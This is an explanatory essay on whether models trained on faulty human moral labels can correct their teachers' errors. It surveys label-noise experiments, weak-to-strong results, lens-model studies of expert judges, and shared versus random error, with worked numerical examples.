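# Can a learner correct its teachers' moral errors? The evidence from label noise and weak-to-strong training

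## What is the argument, and what counts as a teacher's moral error?

Supervised learning trains a program, usually a neural network, on examples paired with answers. Each answer is called a *label*. Whoever supplies the labels (a person, a crowd, another model) is the *teacher* or *supervisor*, and the program that learns from them is the *student*. For each example, the student outputs a probability for every possible answer, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the student's many internal values to make the label more probable. After enough adjustments, the student can classify examples outside the original set.

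A *moral label* records a person's moral verdict on a case. ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 scenarios, has moral labels covering justice, deontology (duties and excuses), virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In one scenario the narrator says, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat," and the student has to classify the act as clearly wrong or not. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) describes where such labels come from. For ETHICS, researchers hired online workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, had several people label the same scenario, required a threshold of agreement (four out of five, for example) and discarded ambiguous items. A larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Its creators released it as a record of what the participants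 thought and explicitly said it was not a standard of right and wrong.

One would expect a student to be at best as good as its labels, because training pushes it to match the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it mathematically competent. This is called *imitation*, where the student learns to predict what the teacher would say instead of what is correct.

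A learner can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train a network to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The doctors who supplied the labels agreed with one another only 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grade of the same image only 70.7% of the time. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels on a different set of images, of handwritten digits, the network they trained made far fewer mistakes than the labels contained. More recent experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* have found that a strong language model can become more accurate than the weaker model that labeled its training data.

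### The argument in premises

Carried over to morality, the results suggest an argument:

1. Students have become more accurate than the faulty labels they learned from.
2. Human moral verdicts are faulty labels.
3. The faults in human moral verdicts are of the kind that students remove.
4. So a student that learns from human moral verdicts can become more accurate about morality than the people who gave them.

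The argument depends most on premise 3, which is easy to leave out. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, because what is true of some faulty labels may not be true of the ones in question. Guan and colleagues restrict their own result in this way, saying that a network's performance is not limited by its teacher's accuracy, "provided the teacher's errors are random." Experiments have shown premise 1, and few people would deny premise 2. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, observes that people judge badly when they are drunk, tired or ill, and show bias when they have a personal stake in the decision.

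At least one paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), states the moral conclusion outright. It responds to a worry it finds in Chaudhuri and Vardi (2014), that a machine that learns morality from people can never be more moral than people. The paper argues that a system that combines many people's views may be morally better than any individual, because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out, and that the learning algorithm may well end up disagreeing with some of the labels in its training set. It also suggests that machine learning might identify general moral principles of which people had been unaware, and that people could then use these to improve their intuitions.

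The reply about aggregation is sound, but it covers only mistakes that individuals do not share. Conitzer (2023) says in lecture slides that individuals' errors are "voted out", but a vote also keeps any mistake the majority makes. The suggestion about new principles could in theory cover shared mistakes too, but Conitzer and colleagues give no example of such a principle and do not explain how to tell a real discovery from a pattern in people's prejudices. They argue from the pooling of opinions, not from experiments with corrupted labels. Anyone who cites label noise or weak-to-strong training as evidence that a machine could correct our moral mistakes is therefore making a further inference, and has to defend premise 3 separately.

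The conclusion also needs some care, because "more accurate than the people" can mean several things. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out four benchmarks. A model's average error could be smaller than

- the error of a typical person,
- the error of everyone's answers averaged together,
- the error of the single best person, or
- the error of whoever happens to be best on each separate question.

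Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily pass the first three, because a model can average out the noise in people's answers and draw on each specialist where that specialist is strong. To pass the last benchmark, the model must combine what different people know to answer questions that none of them could answer, start from better assumptions than theirs, or use knowledge that they have but cannot put into words. A student that corrected a moral mistake shared by all its teachers would have to beat the best of them on that question, which it cannot do just by averaging out their individual quirks.

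### Random, teacher-specific and shared error

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how the mistakes are distributed across cases and teachers. One story illustrates two of the possibilities. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. He was groggy and had no time to look at the charts.

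Suppose he names the wrong patient only because he is half asleep, and would have named the right one on another night. This is a *random error*. It does not depend on the features of the case, so nobody could predict it from them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that people judge the same act differently on different days.

They also remark that the surgeon presumably liked some of his patients more than others. If he regularly favors the ones he likes, a colleague who knew him could predict his mistakes. Surgeons without that attachment would choose differently. This is a *teacher-specific error*, a predictable mistake that one or a few teachers make and most do not.

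A *shared error* is a predictable mistake that most teachers make on the same kind of case. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) cites a 2018 survey on autonomous vehicles in which most respondents thought it better for a car to run over overweight people than athletes. If body weight should not affect whose life a car spares, most respondents made the same mistake. A student trained on their answers would see the wrong label more often than the right one.

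It can be hard to tell from a label what kind of error produced it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention that people's verdicts shift with the wording and order of the scenarios, and from day to day. The day-to-day shifts may be random. But if a certain wording pushes most readers toward the same wrong verdict, the error is shared, even though each reader might experience it as a passing lapse. The classification also depends on which teachers are recruited. A prejudice that nearly everyone in one town holds is a shared error if the labels come from that town, but a teacher-specific one if the town supplies a small part of a worldwide pool.

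### Error without an answer key

In the digit experiment, the researchers knew the true labels because they had started with them and corrupted them on purpose. They had no known true labels for the retinal images, so as a substitute they used the verdicts of three specialists, who discussed each disagreement until they agreed. In morality, even what would make a label true is in dispute. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* lists among the open questions whether moral judgments can be true or false and, if they can, whether their truth is objective or ultimately depends on our attitudes.

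Disagreement alone does not prove that anyone has made an error. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish annotation error, where someone assigns a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people assign different labels for valid reasons. They study judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, but moral labels raise the same problem. Two people may weigh loyalty against honesty differently without either having made an error. A method that treats the rarer answer as noise will then discard a legitimate view and count the change as a correction.

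One way to define a teacher's moral error is as a label the teacher would not give if informed, rational and impartial. This follows from Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's account, which counts a moral judgment as distorted if it rests on ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. They insist that this imposes no outside standard, since people criticize one another for the same failings. *VARIERR NLI* uses a simple version of this test. According to slides from the Lamarr Institute (2025), annotators label items and explain their choices, then judge the labels and explanations in a second round, and a label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejects it. The second round falls far short of making annotators fully informed and impartial.

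The same standard explains what it could mean for a machine to have better ethics than ours. The essay *Supervised learning and self modeling* points out that superhuman chess is easy to define because chess has a fixed goal, but nobody can write down the equivalent of winning for an ethical dilemma. It answers that people can examine their own values and find them lacking by their own standards, as when someone wishes to be more generous.

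On this reading the argument partly succeeds. Fatigue and inattention will produce some mistakes that scatter from case to case, and a student may well remove those. But ignorance can lead many people to the same mistake, because a whole public can lack the same fact. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who claimed that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. (They report that research in 1976 confirmed this.) If Marshall was right, a student that learned from the public's verdicts would have learned the uninformed answer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving survey participants different amounts of information, measuring how their verdicts change, and using the measurements to predict what people would say if they knew more. This remedy uses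 extra evidence to correct the labels rather than relying on training to clean them.

**What later generations will agree on.** John Stuart Mill, quoted in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), observed that the universal belief of one age often becomes "so palpable an absurdity" to the next that people wonder how anyone ever held it. In the course slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks points out that ordinary morality made egregious errors about race, gender and sexual orientation only a few decades ago.

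This reading creates the most trouble for premise 3. The mistakes that later generations condemn most loudly are those that most people shared at the time. A student that learned from typical verdicts of such a period, and averaged out every individual quirk, would have learned a purer form of the period's prejudice. Nor can anyone apply this standard to present verdicts until later generations have judged them. Later opinion can also be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* predicts that future generations will view our judgments much as we view those of the past, so a later consensus is better understood as evidence of an error than as what makes it an error.

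**A moral truth independent of opinion.** If moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, then even informed and impartial people could be mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that such ideal observers might be inaccurate in some cases, and treat their verdicts only as evidence of what is right. The argument's conclusion is most ambitious on this view, since a student might see what all of us would miss even after reflection, but premise 3 is also hardest to check. Say that 70% of annotators call an act right and 30% call it wrong. If there is one true answer, then either 30% or 70% of the labels are mistaken, and the labels alone can't show which. A student that adopts the majority's answer removes the errors if the majority is right, but discards the only correct labels if the majority is wrong. Unanimous labels wouldn't guarantee correctness either, since all the annotators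 could be mistaken.

**Consensus settles the matter.** Some people would reject the search for a standard beyond present opinion. Cunningham notes that human judgment is the ground truth for certain tasks. For example, a sentence has a given meaning if and only if the average person believes that it does, so no computer could understand sentences better than people collectively do. If morality works this way, the majority in the 70/30 case is right by definition and shared error cannot exist. Premise 3 is then true, because the only possible mistakes are departures from the common view. The conclusion also becomes weaker, because a student could state the majority view more reliably than any one of us but could never improve on it.

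Even that limited help may be less useful than it sounds. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* asks whether we can learn anything about how a machine should act from knowing that 70% of annotators approve of an action and 30% disapprove. *A Word on Machine Ethics* objects that the average of people's moral judgments is not inherently correct, and that a standard built from it appeals to the majority without giving anyone the chance to take part or argue back. Hendrycks raises the older objection that cultural relativism, the doctrine that people ought to do whatever their culture says they should, implies that slavery was right wherever people practiced it. On the consensus view, a student that learned from the verdicts of a slaveholding society and judged slavery acceptable would have had no error to correct.

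## Why can a model trained on faulty judgments do better than the judges?

According to Premise 3, students remove the kind of error that human moral verdicts contain. To judge this premise, we need to know how a student can remove any errors when nobody tells it which labels are wrong. It removes random errors by averaging, and we can use a little algebra to work out how much error averaging can remove.

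### Random flips leave the likelier answer in place

Suppose a question has two possible answers, 1 and 0, and *p* is the chance that the true answer is 1 for a case with certain features. In clear cases *p* is close to 1 or 0, and it lies in between when the features don't settle the answer. Suppose also that the teacher knows the true answer but reports the opposite with probability *r*, whatever the case's features.

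The label 1 can then come about in two ways. Either the true answer is 1 and the teacher reports it faithfully, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*, or the true answer is 0 and the teacher flips it, which has probability *r*(1 − *p*). Together:

chance of seeing label 1 = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*r*)*p* + *r*

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more revealing form:

chance of seeing label 1 − ½ = (1 − 2*r*)(*p* − ½)

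As long as *r* is below one half, the factor (1 − 2*r*) is positive, so both sides have the same sign. Flipping labels moves the chance of a 1 closer to one half but never past it. If 1 is more likely than 0 to be the true answer, it is also more likely to be the label.

With *r* = 0.3 the formula becomes 0.4*p* + 0.3. The teacher therefore labels a case 1 with probability 70% if the true answer is certainly 1, and 30% if it is certainly 0. A student that learned these probabilities and always chose the likelier answer would be right about every clear case, even though its teacher gets 30% of them wrong. Ordinary training pushes a student toward these probabilities, because the usual penalty is smallest when the student's probability for an answer equals the share of similar cases with that label.

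Learning from faulty labels takes more data. A single label from a perfect teacher settles a clear case. At *r* = 0.3, a single label is wrong 30% of the time and the majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time. Getting that figure below 3% takes 21 labels. At *r* = 0.45, the same confidence takes about 400 labels. At *r* = 0.5, no number of labels is enough, because the formula gives one half whatever the true answer is.

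In practice nobody labels one case 21 times, and the student doesn't need them to. An adjustment that makes the answer "7" more probable for one picture of a seven also makes it more probable for similar pictures, so each label counts as a vote on all of them. This works only if the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly across different kinds of cases. A teacher who errs on 30% of cases overall may err on 60% of one kind, and the student will learn the wrong answer for that kind.

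When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can learn the correct one even if most of the labels are wrong, as long as the correct answer is more common among the labels than any single wrong answer.

### The image experiments of 2017

Guan and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. They then gave each training label a 50% chance of being changed to one of the nine wrong digits, and the network trained on those labels misread 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the network misread 8.23%, about a tenth of the error rate of its training labels.

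At that level of corruption, a picture of a seven still has a 20% chance of being labeled 7, while each wrong digit has a chance of about 9%. The two chances would be equal if 90% of the labels were wrong. Guan and colleagues report that the student's error rate rises sharply only once the teacher is extremely unreliable. They corrupted the labels once, before training began, so each picture kept the same label throughout, and the network could average out mistakes only across different pictures.

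They also estimated how many unreliable labels it takes to replace a correct one, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the truth. A correct digit label carries 2.3 units, and a label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the unreliable labels should be as useful as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results, so the student needed roughly sixty unreliable labels to replace each correct one.

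The teacher's errors are random here, as their condition requires, because a random number generator produced them without using the picture. In their main experiment, the teachers were doctors grading retinal photographs, and they had habits of their own. A network that learned the doctors' average opinion disagreed with the specialists' agreed grade on 23.83% of test images. A second network learned to predict each doctor's grade separately and averaged the predictions, which reduced the error to 21.86%. Learning how much weight to give each doctor reduced it further, to 20.58%.

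Guan and colleagues chose the weights without an answer key, picking those that made the predicted opinions of doctors who had not graded an image match the grades of those who had. A doctor with odd habits loses influence under this scheme, so it can reduce teacher-specific error. But if most of the doctors share a mistake, none of them would lose influence for it, because they would all appear to confirm one another.

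Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much noisier labels. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, they added up to 100 random labels for every clean one. At that level, only 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 by pure chance, but their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, the best network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they added five random labels per clean one, and the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

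Their explanation restates the algebra above. A network adjusts its internal values after each batch of examples, following the average of the changes that the individual labels would produce. The changes from random labels go in all directions and roughly cancel out. Correct labels are slightly more common than any particular wrong label, and their changes add up. Rolnick and colleagues show that with an infinitely large batch, more noise would shrink each adjustment without altering its direction. As expected, larger batches made their networks more robust to noise.

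Real teachers make some mistakes more often than others, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise. They added 20 noisy labels to MNIST for each clean one and made one wrong digit increasingly common among the noisy labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the favored wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. It made little difference whether the favored label was a digit that networks easily confuse with the true one. The student thus corrected an error that is systematic in an ordinary sense, since a four that is often labeled 9 is wrong in a predictable direction.

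However, the noise depended at most on the true class and never on the picture. A badly written four was no more likely to be labeled 9 than a neat one, so every group of similar fours had the same mixture of labels, and the correct label was the most common. People, by contrast, tend to make their mistakes on badly written digits.

The student again needed more data to overcome the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones. When each came with fifty, it needed about 10,000, which makes over half a million labels in total. The results may also look better than they should because most of the noisy examples repeated the same pictures with new labels, so the network could average over many labels for a single picture. Rolnick and colleagues found essentially no difference when they used new pictures instead, but they ran that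 check only on MNIST.

### When the student memorizes the mistakes

The explanation so far assumes that the student learns how often each label occurs among similar cases. But a large network can also memorize its training set, including the mistakes. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes early work that found standard networks can fit an entire dataset of randomly assigned labels, where there is no pattern to learn.

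Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, show how much memorization reduces accuracy. They replaced a share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random draws from the ten classes and trained networks until they fit nearly all the labels. A random draw picks the true class one time in ten, so we can calculate what share of the labels were still correct and compare it with the accuracy of the student, a standard image network, on new photographs.

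| Labels replaced at random | Labels still correct | Student after ordinary training | Student after DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 58.5% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 28% | 27.3% | 92.9% |
| 90% | 19% | 17.2% | 75.4% |

After ordinary training, the student was about as accurate as its labels and had lost nearly all of its gain over the teacher. In effect, the student gives a new photograph the label of the training photographs it most resembles, even if that label is wrong. The last column shows that the labels contained enough information for a much better result. DivideMix is a training method that tries to detect unreliable labels and treats those examples as unlabeled.

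Methods of this kind exploit the order in which networks learn. *ChronoSelect* credits Arpit and colleagues with the finding that networks learn simple, general patterns first and fit the exceptions later. Intuitively, this is because thousands of correctly labeled cat pictures require similar adjustments from the first step on, while the network has to store each mislabeled one separately. For a while, therefore, the network gives the correct answer even for many training examples whose labels are wrong. *Early stopping* ends training during that period. Other methods use the same period to sort the labels, treating those the network predicts easily as probably correct.

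To decide when to stop training, one can track the student's accuracy on labeled examples that were set aside. Those labels may be noisy too. If they flip at random at rate *r*, a student with true accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of (1 − 2*r*)*a* + *r*, by the earlier formula, so measured accuracy still rises and falls with true accuracy.

Researchers are still looking for better rules for when to stop training. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested a rule that stops at the peak of a measure of statistical complexity. It worked at low noise but failed at high noise, where established rules did better, including checking the model against noisy labels set aside from training. Memorizing wrong answers does not always do much damage, however. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorized wrong answers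 on synthetic reasoning tasks, such as addition. The models stored those answers by slightly shifting the mechanisms they used for correct ones, which did little harm to their performance on new problems.

All of this relies on the truth being easier to learn than the mistakes. That is always so when the mistakes are random, because they have no pattern to learn, but it may not be when the mistakes follow a pattern. Li and colleagues built an example by coloring one pixel of each CIFAR-10 photograph pink and making the position of that pixel the correct answer. The wrong labels named the object in the photograph instead. They trained two networks on data of this kind, with noise in half of the labels. A simple network that learns positions readily labeled 90% of new images correctly. A convolutional network, which is suited to recognizing objects, managed only 68%. DivideMix brought both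 close to 100%, but when Li and colleagues raised the share of noisy labels to three quarters, both networks did worse with it than with ordinary training. So even when the correct label is the most common one, how much of the error a student absorbs also depends on what that student learns easily.

### Real human mistakes are harder to remove

The 2017 experiments used artificial noise, and later researchers asked whether the result carries over to mistakes people actually make. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, with three workers per photograph. All three agreed on 60% of the photographs, and a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time.

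Wei and colleagues made several sets of labels from these answers, including the majority vote, one worker's answer per photograph, and a deliberately bad set that used a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers had given one. For each set, they also made an artificial set with the same rates of confusion between classes, but with the mistakes assigned regardless of the picture. The table gives the students' accuracy on new photographs. Ordinary training on entirely correct labels reached 92.9%.

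| Label set | Labels correct | Ordinary training, human mistakes | Ordinary training, artificial twin | DivideMix, human mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| One worker per photograph | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
| Deliberately bad set | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.6% |

When the mistakes were artificial, the student trained on a single worker's labels was 8 points more accurate than those labels. When the mistakes were human, it was only about 2 points more accurate, and the student trained on the majority vote was 3 points less accurate than its labels. The comparison is slightly unfair to the student, because its accuracy is measured on new photographs and the labels' accuracy on the training photographs. The artificial and human labels had the same number of mistakes between the same classes, so the difference must come from which photographs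 were mislabeled.

Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting the photographs of each class into five groups of similar images. The mixture of labels differed between groups far more than chance would allow. Errors that depend on the image in this way are called *instance-dependent noise*. The network also memorized wrong human labels more easily than artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. If a truck looks like a car in one photograph, similar photographs also look like cars and are likely to carry the same wrong label.

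The table's last column shows that DivideMix recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and on the majority-vote set it even did better than ordinary training with perfect labels. But most of these photographs belonged to groups in which the correct label was still the most common. In a companion dataset with a hundred classes, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so there is no reason to expect averaging or early stopping to favor the correct label for those pictures.

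The companion dataset also contains answers that are counted as mistakes but may be correct. Some workers answered "man" where the official label was "flatfish," because the photograph showed a man holding a flatfish.

Recent work suggests that the methods for handling noise are less dependable than they look in the last column. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damaged images with blur, specks and other corruptions, then had a panel of trained classifiers label them. The resulting mistakes followed patterns. Severe blur often pushed labels toward "cat," and heavy specks pushed them toward "frog," whatever the photograph showed.

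Islam and colleagues then tested DivideMix and another popular method, Co-Teaching, against an older benchmark whose mistakes come from unreliable classifiers labeling undamaged images. At low and medium noise rates, the two benchmarks gave similar results. At higher rates, both methods failed on some kinds of damage in ways that did not appear on the older benchmark at comparable rates. Even with only 11% of the labels wrong, DivideMix scored 69.2% on the older benchmark, compared with 84.4% for ordinary training, so other set-ups may not reach the 95% that Wei and colleagues obtained. Islam and colleagues conclude that the structure of the noise matters as well as its rate. Applying these results to moral labels would therefore require knowing how people's mistakes are distributed across cases, which can't be learned from an overall rate of disagreement or inconsistency.

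### Statistical models of expert judges

Psychologists found this effect with human judges long before researchers saw it in neural networks. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, given only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist by computing the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He built these models without using the patients' actual diagnoses, which he kept for testing.

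The models were usually more accurate than the psychologists. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. For 86% of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

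Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days." Boredom, fatigue and distraction make people rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and a formula always gives the same answer. The *lens-model equation*, which psychologists developed in the 1960s, makes the explanation precise. It splits a judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the truth, into four ingredients:

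accuracy of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- **Re** is the predictability of the world: how well the best possible weighted sum of the available cues predicts the truth.
- **Rs** is the consistency of the judge: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own judgments.
- **G** is the match between the two sums, so it is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as one should.
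- **C** captures knowledge outside the sums. It is positive if the judge's departures from the judge's own formula tend to go in the direction of the truth.

A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is simply G × Re.

Suppose G = 0.8, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and the model's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The model is more accurate because Rs, the factor for the judge's inconsistency, no longer applies. G remains because the model copies the judge's weights, including the wrong ones. Correcting the weights would raise G to 1 and accuracy to 0.7, but this would take information about the truth that the judge's verdicts don't contain.

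The model can also be less accurate than the judge. If C were 0.3 instead of 0, the judge's accuracy would be about 0.58, slightly above the model's. Such a judge departs from the formula for good reasons, perhaps after noticing a combination of cues that a weighted sum cannot express, and the model discards those departures along with the lapses.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version reports 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Re, 0.80 for Rs and only 0.05 for C. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger where the world was more predictable and the judges less consistent, as Camerer had found in 1981. It was smaller for more expert judges.

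Taken at face value, these averages imply that perfect weights would have given an accuracy of 0.79. The model, by removing the judges' inconsistency, closes only a little more than a third of the gap between their accuracy and that figure. Most of the rest is due to wrong weights. The figures are rough. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a proper test would apply each model to new cases, which their data did not allow, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews failed to correct for measurement error.

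Some of the gain may come from consistency alone, rather than from learning good principles that the judge applies unreliably. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, defended formulas that give every cue the same weight, and discussed using one to decide which bullets the Denver police should carry. Karelaia and Hogarth also regard equal weights as a good default. If a formula can do well without copying anyone's weights, part of the benefit comes from combining the cues the same way every time. People still have to choose the cues and decide whether each one counts for or against, and prejudice can affect those choices.

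Goldberg's study also tested a group as the teacher. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical individual and the typical model. A model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already raised consistency (Rs) from 0.77 for the typical psychologist to 0.89 for the group, which left less inconsistency for a model to remove. But it raised the match of the weights (G) only from 0.68 to 0.72, because the psychologists tended to misjudge the same scores in the same way. A simple actuarial formula that combined only five of the questionnaire scores reached a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges have "common misconceptions" about how much a piece of information is worth, a model of those judges will weight it wrongly too.

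## What happens when most teachers make the same mistake?

The averaging argument assumed that a teacher errs at the same rate on every case. People probably don't. They might nearly all be right that it is wrong to rob a neighbor, and mostly wrong about some other kind of case. For such instance-dependent noise, the earlier formula still works if we apply it to one kind of case at a time, letting the chance *p* that the true answer is 1 and the flip rate *r* both depend on the case's features *x*:

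chance of seeing label 1 − ½ = (1 − 2*r*(*x*)) × (*p*(*x*) − ½)

Wherever the error rate *r*(*x*) is below one half, the more likely answer is still the more likely label, even if the rate varies between kinds of case. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, credit this result to Menon and colleagues (2018). Wherever *r*(*x*) is above one half, the more likely label is the wrong one, so the best possible predictor of the labels is wrong about every clear case of that kind.

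When most teachers make the same mistake, more data makes the problem worse. If 80% of the labels for some kind of case are wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong about 90% of the time, and the majority of 21 is wrong 99.9% of the time.

The incorrect label can also become the most common one when teachers are right more often than not. Suppose that, given the features of a case, there is a 60% chance that the act was wrong, and that teachers label 30% of wrong acts acceptable but never label an acceptable act wrong. They make mistakes in only 18% of such cases, but they apply the label "wrong" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so a student that picks the likelier label will call all of these acts acceptable. Lopsided mistakes have this effect only where the truth is uncertain. If the act was certainly wrong, 70% of the labels would be correct.

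### One set of labels, two worlds

Suppose that teachers label acts as wrong or acceptable, and that 15% of the cases are harms by omission, such as knowing that a coworker's food is contaminated and not warning them. Suppose these omissions are wrong, but teachers label them acceptable 80% of the time. The other 85% are ordinary cases, where each label has a 10% chance of being incorrect. These numbers are invented, and a later section covers the evidence on how people judge omissions.

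The teachers' accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 79.5%. A student that learns the majority verdict for each kind of case does better overall:

| | Ordinary cases | Omissions | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' labels | 90% correct | 20% correct | 79.5% correct |
| Student | 100% correct | 0% correct | 85% correct |

The student corrected its teachers' random errors, but it got every omission wrong, while the teachers got 80% of them wrong. Someone who checked only the last column would miss this and conclude that the student had corrected its teachers. Someone who asked five of the teachers about an omission would probably find at least one who disagreed with the majority. The student's verdicts on omissions always match the majority's, though its probabilities might still show the 80/20 split. With these error rates, the student is more accurate than its teachers overall as long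 as omissions make up less than a third of all cases.

The example assumes that the student can distinguish omissions from acts. A student that could not might treat letting someone eat the food the same way as serving it to them, and so reach the right verdict by accident.

The same labels could also come from a world in which the majority is right about omissions, perhaps because the duty to prevent harm is weaker than the duty not to cause it. The teachers' accuracy would then be 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 88.5%, and the student's would be 100%. The student would be the same, because it learned from the same labels, but it would have removed all of its teachers' mistakes instead of making a prejudice uniform.

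As with the earlier 70/30 split, no analysis of the labels can reveal which world we are in. Two randomly chosen teachers agree on 82% of ordinary cases and 68% of omissions in both worlds. The lower figure marks omissions as contested without showing which side is right. A student could respond to this uncertainty in several ways, with the following overall accuracy:

| Student's verdict on omissions | If the majority is wrong | If the majority is right |
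|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 85% | 100% |
| A coin toss | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| The minority's | 100% | 85% |

The coin toss gives the best guarantee, and this is a general result. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the labels reveal about each case by their *relative signal strength*. For a question with two answers, this is how far an answer's probability is from one half under the teachers' labels, divided by how far it is from one half under the true labels. It is zero if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. When teachers flip both answers at the same rate, *r*(*x*), it equals 1 − 2*r*(*x*), or zero if that is negative. In the first world it is 0.8 for ordinary cases and zero for omissions.

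Zhu and colleagues prove that if the signal may be missing in a share ε of cases, no method that uses only the labels can guarantee an extra error below ε/2 on a two-answer question, however many labels it has. Here ε is 15%, so the limit is 7.5%, the same as the extra error from the coin toss. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, has an extra error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. A better algorithm could therefore at most halve the worst-case extra error, and to do so it would have to identify which cases lack a signal.

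Simple methods can work well when the correct label is usually the most common one. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained on images without labels and fitted a simple classifier on top of it, making no allowance for label noise. The classifier achieved the best results at the time on the photographs that Wei and colleagues had paid online workers to label.

Im and Grigas reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They bound the gap between a model trained on noisy labels and one trained on correct labels by the sum of two terms, one that vanishes as the data grows and one that is proportional to the noise and remains. They also prove that no method can fully remove the second term when errors may depend on both the case and the true answer. They conclude that learning in that case requires some correctly labeled examples or strong assumptions about the data.

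### Experiments with concentrated mistakes

These theorems describe the worst case. To see what networks do in practice, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, made 20% of the labels in MNIST wrong in two different arrangements. The network still classified almost 100% of new digits correctly when the wrong labels were spread at random, but only about 80% when they were concentrated among similar images.

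To concentrate the mistakes, they used a network trained on correct labels to sort the images of each digit into clusters of similar images. They then chose one cluster per digit and gave every image in it the same wrong label. Their example is an annotator sorting pictures of cats and dogs who labels every poodle a cat.

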